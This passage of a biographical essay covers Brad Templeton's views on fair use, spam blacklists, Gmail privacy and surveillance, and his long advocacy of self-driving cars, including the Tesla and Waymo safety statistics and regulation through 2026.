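He explained fair use, the American copyright exception for purposes such as criticism and news reporting, by asking why someone wanted to copy. Reproducing part of a newspaper article was probably fair if the aim was to criticise the newspaper, but probably not if it was to avoid writing one's own account. He last revised the essay in 2008, and Stanford's *Copyright & Fair Use Articles* lists it as a general resource. In the essay's summary he called fan fiction a copyright violation, but in the fuller discussion he was more careful, writing that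 no court had ruled on the question and that some non-commercial stories might be fair use.

In April 2001, Mastercard's lawyers demanded that Templeton remove a two-year-old joke about the Columbine school shooting from the Rec.Humor.Funny website. The joke imitated the company's "Priceless" advertisements, which listed the prices of several things and ended with something money could not buy. Templeton himself called it "pretty sick and offensive", but he refused to remove it and answered with another parody. This one listed threatening letters to satirists who might not know the law at $500 and the Supreme Court decisions protecting parody as "Priceless". *Humorless Mastercard lawyers threaten rec.humor.funny newsgroup* (McCullagh and Templeton, 2001) reproduces the second parody in full.

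Mastercard backed down, according to *Mastercard lawyers threaten Attrition.org over satire site* (McCullagh, 2001). By June it was pursuing a second site. Its lawyer, Hamburg (2001), claimed trademark and copyright infringement, as well as "dilution", the weakening of a famous brand.

Templeton called the protection of parody well established, but Mastercard was already suing the presidential candidate Ralph Nader over a campaign advertisement in the same format (Stanford CIS, 2004). A federal court did not rule for Nader until March 2004. The Columbine joke was also a harder case than Templeton suggested. His copyright essay had described the parody exception as a right to make fun of the work being copied, and a joke about a school shooting does not clearly make fun of a credit card company.

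American Express sent him a similar demand in 2004 over a 13-year-old joke called "American Expressway". Boing Boing (2004) reported that he posted the letter online with a mock advertisement for a service that threatens satirists.

### Spam and the innocent sender

Templeton began by researching how junk e-mail came to be called "spam", then looked for the earliest example. *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam* (Templeton, 2003) dates that example to 3 May 1978, when Gary Thuerk, a marketer at DEC, e-mailed ARPANET's west coast users an invitation to see a new computer. Thuerk and an engineer took the addresses from a printed directory. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses, and the rest spilled into the message.

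Templeton interviewed Thuerk and also reproduced the message and some of the replies in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*. The agency that ran ARPANET called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rule reserving the network for government business. Richard Stallman, later a leader of the free software movement, defended the message before he had seen it, but changed his mind when someone forwarded him a copy with its enormous list of addresses. Templeton found an earlier mass message, from 1971, but it reached only the users of a single computer system at MIT.

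By 2003 Templeton feared that opponents of spam were abandoning principles they would defend elsewhere. Many mail operators used blacklists to refuse messages from certain addresses. Some blacklists covered every customer of an internet provider that had failed to stop a spammer, in the hope that the innocent customers would force the provider to act. Templeton objected to punishing these customers for someone else's conduct. He also opposed requiring every sender to prove their identity, because this would end anonymous e-mail.

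Defenders of blacklists replied that mail servers are private property, that operators choose whether to use a list, and that the First Amendment restricts only the government. Stanford's supporters had made much the same argument about newsgroups in 1989. In *Private Property, Free Speech and Spam*, Templeton accepted the legal point but argued that a pamphleteer could use public streets, whereas every message on the internet has to cross someone's property. If a private blacklist could cut a person off from half the world, he wrote, its operators needed checks on their power just as a government did. The EFF (2004) later warned that anti-spam tools could also favour senders with money over noncommercial mailing lists. Templeton's argument is persuasive for a blacklist that many large providers use, but much less so for one person's decision to refuse mail, which he defended as a right.

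In *Best way to end spam*, Templeton proposed limiting the volume of mail instead. Mail would pass freely from senders on an approved list, who could be held accountable through a contract, a law or a financial bond. All other mail would go through relay computers that counted the messages from each address and shared their totals. The relays would forward ordinary letters at once, queue a sudden burst and reject a full-scale spam attack. People could still write anonymously to strangers, but not in bulk.

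Templeton recognised that a spammer could evade the limit by breaking into many PCs and sending a few messages from each, but he expected very few to manage it. In a 2008 update to his history of spam, he reported that many people believed most spam now came from hijacked machines. Counting messages worked badly when a million computers each sent one. Content filters, which he had criticised for blocking legitimate mail, had improved enough to keep many people's mailboxes fairly clean.

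### Gmail and recorded surveillance

In 2004 Google introduced Gmail, which offered a gigabyte of free storage and showed advertisements based on the words in each message. A coalition of privacy groups asked Google to delay the service, and a California state senator proposed banning the advertising. The EFF raised concerns but declined to join the coalition. Templeton disclosed that he was a friend of Google's managers, had consulted for the company and earned money from its advertisements.

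In *Privacy Subtleties of GMail*, Templeton called the fear of a computer scanning mail to choose advertisements largely baseless and worried more about storage. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, police needed a warrant to intercept e-mail, but the government could use easier rules to obtain messages stored for more than 180 days, and Gmail encouraged people to keep everything. Users who agreed to let Google index their mail might also lead the law to treat it as an ordinary database rather than private correspondence. Searching a million homes would be too expensive, but once everyone's mail was on a company's servers, a change in law or policy might be enough to make a mass search possible. He urged Google to encrypt stored mail with the user's password and to lobby for a stronger law.

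The most direct reply was that nobody had to use Gmail. *The Flap Over Gmail* (2004) described it as a voluntary trade of information for a mailbox, on terms anyone could read and refuse, and objected to people who wanted to "protect me from myself". Templeton agreed that avoiding the service was a reasonable choice. But this argument did not cover people who wrote to Gmail users, since they had accepted no terms and might not know where their letters were going if the recipient forwarded mail from another address. Templeton admitted that his legal fears were less certain, because the courts had not yet ruled. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needed a warrant to obtain the contents of e-mail from a provider.

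Templeton (2003) had made a related argument about cameras the year before Gmail. In *Brad Templeton on surveillance column*, he suggested that "P-Day", the symbolic end of privacy, might already have passed. Face recognition could not yet follow everyone, but storage was becoming cheap enough to keep what the cameras recorded. Once the software improved, someone could run it on the old recordings and work out where people had been years earlier. Banning face recognition at the time would not have prevented this, because the recordings would still exist when the software improved.

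Salon's *Three cheers for the Surveillance Society!* (2004) answered such fears differently, arguing that surveillance is acceptable if citizens can watch the authorities too. Watching them could expose abuses, but only if the public had comparable access to the cameras and archives. The argument also does not address Templeton's point, at the end of his Gmail essay, that people who think they are being watched behave less freely. He asked readers whether they were the same person at their mother's holiday dinner as in their first year away at university.

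## Self-driving cars, Singularity University and current writing, 2007 to 2026

Templeton was still chairman of the EFF when he took up self-driving cars in 2007. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been holding prize races for them because the military wanted driverless vehicles to carry supplies through war zones. No car finished the first race, in the Mojave Desert in 2004. Five completed the second a year later, and in November 2007 the entrants drove among other traffic on a disused air base.

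The races persuaded Templeton that self-driving cars, which he called robocars, could arrive soon. In July 2008 he published 33,000 words of essays about them and announced the series on his blog, Brad Ideas, in *Robocars are the future* (Templeton, 2008). He thought no other computing project achievable in a modest amount of time could do more good. He wrote that AI and nanotechnology would have "grander consequences" but would take longer. He mentioned AI only in passing and did not go on to discuss loss of control over it, its effect on jobs or how to regulate it.

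### What the essays argue

Templeton was more interested in what a robocar could do with nobody inside than in the common idea of it as a chauffeur. An empty car could park itself out of the way, go to recharge, or drive to its next customer. Many of his larger claims follow from this ability to drive empty.

Electric cars in 2008 had expensive batteries and limited range. Templeton argued that a robotaxi service could avoid both problems by sending a car with enough charge for the trip, which would then recharge itself, even at an inconvenient charging point. The service could also match the vehicle to the passenger, sending a very light one-person car to someone commuting alone. In *The Numbers*, Templeton puts the energy use of such a car at about 300 BTU per passenger-mile, a twelfth of the average for either American cars or American public transport. Part of the saving comes from leaving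 out safety equipment, which he says makes up 30 per cent of a modern car's weight and protects people from human driving. But he also intended the cars to share the road with human drivers from the start, when passengers would still need that protection.

He expected robocars to free much of the land under some 600 million American parking spaces and to end traditional mass transit. When a reader objected that trains in Hong Kong and Japan were far fuller than American ones, Templeton replied that they still used more energy than essentially an electric tricycle with a light shell. He did not address space in that reply, though a full train brings a thousand people into a city centre without adding a thousand vehicles to its streets.

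In *Where Robot Cars (Robocars) Can Really Take Us*, the main page of his robocar essays, Templeton argued that robocars need no special lanes, central control or public money. Rich enthusiasts would buy the first ones, and competition would improve them for everyone else, as it had with electronics. Some benefits could come earlier from small delivery robots and the "whistlecar", which drives itself to a customer who then takes the wheel. He thought cities would reserve central areas for robocars only once robocars made up about 60 per cent of traffic, because people would otherwise see the zones as a privilege for the rich.

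Templeton also lists drawbacks of self-driving cars in *Downsides to robocars*. He begins with health, because a vehicle that carries people from door to door, and perhaps inside the building, leaves them little reason to walk.

### Working through the numbers

To estimate the time robocars could save, Templeton starts with the roughly 50 billion hours he says Americans spend each year driving about 3 trillion miles. Those hours are worth well over a trillion dollars at the average wage, or about 8 per cent of GDP at the time, and $350 billion at a $7 minimum wage. In *The Implications of Robot Cars and Taxis*, he compares them with 240 billion hours of work, a ratio of about one hour of driving to every five on the job.

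The miles and hours imply an average speed of 60 miles an hour, yet by his own account about 60 per cent of the miles are on slower streets. At 35 miles an hour the total would be about 86 billion hours, so he probably undercounted the hours. But he also valued each hour too highly. A passenger in a robocar still spends the hour in a car, and gains a full hour's wage only if they can work there as well as at a desk. Combining 86 billion hours with his lower value of $7 an hour still gives a very large sum, about $600 billion a year.

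The number of lives saved depends on how much safer the cars are. The main page gives a figure of 33,000 a year in the United States, which is nearly every road death. *The Numbers* assumes that nobody will deploy robocars until they crash 10 to 50 times less often than people. If robocars replaced every human driver, a tenfold improvement would prevent 31,500 of the 35,000 deaths it lists, and a fiftyfold improvement would prevent 34,300.

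His worldwide totals are much rougher. He multiplies the American figures by 5 on one page and by 10 to 20 on the other.

### Privacy and security

Because of Templeton's work at the EFF, readers expected him to address privacy. Jeff Rush, an engineer who was one of the first to comment on the essays, warned that robocars would leave a record of everywhere their owners went. He also warned that hackers might get into the system, and that a government facing protests could shut cars down, extending the no-fly list to a "Do-Not-Drive list".

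Templeton answered that he had already written a chapter on the subject, and that anonymous robotaxi rides were one of the harder problems. A company would want to know who had wrecked its car, so it would probably insist on identifying every passenger. He suggested that riders could build a reputation under a pseudonym, or that an insurer could promise to pay for damage without revealing the rider's name. He admitted that making such arrangements normal would take work.

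Another reader thought Rush's fears applied only to a centralised system, which Templeton was not proposing. That reply was fair when robocars were expected to be individually owned, but it is weaker for a robotaxi fleet, where one company dispatches every car and keeps records of every trip.

### Google, Singularity University and the start-ups

From about 2010, Templeton spent two years advising Google's self-driving car team, which later became Waymo, on strategy and future technologies. Google had begun testing its cars the year before. This account is his own. Some of his biographies say he "advised" the team and others say he "worked" on it, but none describes a particular decision he influenced.

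He was also teaching at Singularity University, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in Silicon Valley in 2008. It grants no degrees but runs courses and conferences for executives and entrepreneurs on how fast-changing technologies may affect the world. Templeton joined the founding faculty in 2009 and chaired the computing track from 2010 to 2017. The introduction he supplies for conference hosts still describes him as the current chair, although a longer biography on the same page gives 2017 as the end date.

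He taught about robocars, among other subjects. At the organisation's Berlin summit, he told the audience that robots "don't drink and drive" and do not grow old and slow, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Several of the companies he has advised were building things the essays had described. Starship makes small delivery robots, and Nimbus was developing very small vehicles. He also advised the robotaxi developers Zoox and Cruise, the self-driving truck company Otto, and Deepen AI, which makes tools for AI developers. Another client, Quanergy, made lidar, a sensor that measures distances with pulses of laser light.

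These connections matter because Templeton now writes about the same industry for Forbes. Waymo grew out of a team he advised, and Tesla, Waymo's best-known rival, has chosen not to use lidar sensors. Start-ups often pay advisers in shares, but his biographies mention no shareholdings, so they don't show whether he would gain or lose from Tesla's success. He also owns a Tesla and says he once spent an hour trying to persuade Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, to build robotaxis, according to *Robotaxi Rivals*, a summary of one of his 2025 columns by EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories.

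### Tesla's cameras and Waymo's lidar

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla relies on cameras and software trained to interpret their images. Musk had promised cars with nobody in them, but when Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat with a finger on a door button that probably now worked as a stop switch.

Templeton (2025), in *Tesla Misses Robotaxi Launch Date, Goes With Safety Drivers*, a Forbes column he reposted on his blog, considered launching with safety drivers a different and much smaller achievement than launching without them. A car with a safety driver, an employee ready to take over, can run a taxi service even if it needs help once a day. Without one, it has to go more than 500,000 miles, which he called a human lifetime of driving. Musk had promised milestone 15 on a scale Templeton drew up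 in 2021, and delivered milestone 9. Templeton saw no safety benefit in moving the employee to the passenger seat and suspected that Tesla did it for appearances. But he thought the company was right not to send the cars out alone before they were ready.

He was less definite about the cameras. Rain could obscure them because only the front ones had a wiper, and many people feared they would see poorly at night, when lidar works very well. He described Full Self-Driving (FSD), the supervised system Tesla sells to its customers, as not "even remotely close" to robotaxi standard. He had given it an F when he first tried it. Yet he left open whether Tesla would need its safety drivers for a month, several years or as long as it kept its current hardware.

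Tesla argues that people drive by sight, so cameras should be enough if the software is good enough. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla has already sold millions of cars with them. If the approach works, Tesla could expand far faster than a company that has to put costly sensors in every vehicle. Waymo argues that software cannot make up for what a car's sensors miss. It told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that visibility was far better in its own training work when all three sensors operated together. Waymo designed its system around those sensors, so its results are weaker evidence of how well a system built for cameras alone could do.

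By January 2026 Tesla was running cars in Austin that it called unsupervised, while employees followed in chase cars. That summer its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", and presented this as proof that cameras were enough.

### How many miles make a car safe

Templeton's Forbes column of 23 January 2026 gives a way to judge that number. In a passage reproduced in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, he wrote that people have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles and a minor one about every 150,000. Someone who sees a car make 200 perfect drives in a row thinks it is almost ready, when it has gone about 1 per cent of the way. That percentage is right if the trips are seven or eight miles long, since 200 of them add up to about 1,500 miles, or 1 per cent of 150,000.

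The same reasoning applies to Tesla's 380,000 miles. At one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, human drivers would have an average of 0.76 crashes over that distance. If crashes happen at random, they would have none about 47 per cent of the time. Tesla would need roughly 1.5 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars were better than the human average. Tesla also decided for itself which incidents were "notable".

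Templeton has also accused Tesla of misleading people with its statistics for supervised driving. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which looks almost 13 times better than his figure for human drivers. He objects that Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag went off, mostly on freeways, and compares them with a broader set of crashes on all kinds of roads. He believes the true rates are similar. In the January column, he asked why a company so fond of bold predictions was "shy about data".

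Comparing Waymo with human drivers has the opposite problem, because people don't report about half of their crashes, while federal rules for a time required self-driving companies to log even a scraped undercarriage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, therefore counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to a July 2026 summary by Safe Home Alabama (2026).

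This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less, and it comes from outside the company. By that measure, they are about three times better than people, well short of the tenfold improvement Templeton had expected before deployment. If deaths fell by the same proportion, replacing every American driver would save about 24,000 lives a year, but it is too early to tell whether they would. On Templeton's figures, human drivers cause about one death per 86 million miles, and by the summer of 2026 Waymo had driven more than 190 million miles without a driver. Average drivers would have caused about two deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

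In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, written before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) added that cities had many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the cars did prove safer. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, objects for a different reason: he expects people to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, especially when a car endangers schoolchildren, and thinks they will not accept a good average as an excuse. Templeton, by contrast, has written that "perfection is not a possible goal" and that the task is to separate the accidents any large fleet will have from errors showing that a company deployed too early. Koopman better predicts how the public reacts, since, as Templeton himself points out, two self-driving teams ended after serious collisions with pedestrians.

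### How much to regulate

Templeton favours "light touch" regulation of self-driving cars. He argues that human drivers kill another 33,000 Americans for every year that the cars are late, so a rule that delays them leads to more deaths even if it prevents some accidents. When the federal road safety regulator made Tesla stop its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software from rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, he called the order "probably a terrible idea", despite his low opinion of the product. He worried about the regulator's new power over how software drives.

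Delaying self-driving cars does harm only if they are already safer than human drivers and a rule keeps large numbers of them off the road. A small trial fleet saves few lives in a year, whereas one badly handled crash can end a company. Templeton's argument therefore applies much better to Waymo after the IIHS study than to a newcomer with a few hundred thousand miles of driving.

In December 2025 a power cut hit a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and stalled Waymo cars blocked streets, a problem that crash statistics don't measure. The company said its cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally asked remote staff to confirm, and a citywide blackout produces many such requests at once. Waymo suspended the service until the next day. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman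 said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

In January, Templeton spoke on a panel about the blackout on KQED, the San Francisco public radio station. In 2008 he had imagined an ambulance driving straight into a crowd of robocars, which would part for it like a school of fish. He had long recommended that companies be able to steer a stuck car off the road by remote control, and noted in June 2025 that Waymo had recently added a limited version of this. The blackout supports his recommendation, but it also supports Koopman, because Waymo had a strong commercial reason to prepare for a power cut and still did not prepare well enough.

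### The forecasts in 2026

Templeton's main page, which he updated around 2018, correctly predicted that robocars would go into commercial use in the 2020s. By April 2026 anyone with a smartphone could hail a Waymo in Atlanta, Austin, San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article. This was sooner than some of his readers expected. In *RoboCar's could save our cities, according to Brad Templeton*, written when Google was still testing modified Priuses, Herron thought cities might start to see such cars in "20 years or so".

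Templeton had expected rich enthusiasts to buy the first self-driving cars, but Waymo operates its cars only in fleets, and *Regulating Robotaxis* observes that "automated vehicle" now means almost the same thing as "robotaxi". He had also expected robocars to solve the battery problem of electric cars. Batteries improved without them, and millions of people bought electric cars that they drive themselves.

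His estimates assume a country in which machines do nearly all the driving. Robotaxis are still far from that scale, and Waymo's service covers only parts of a few cities.
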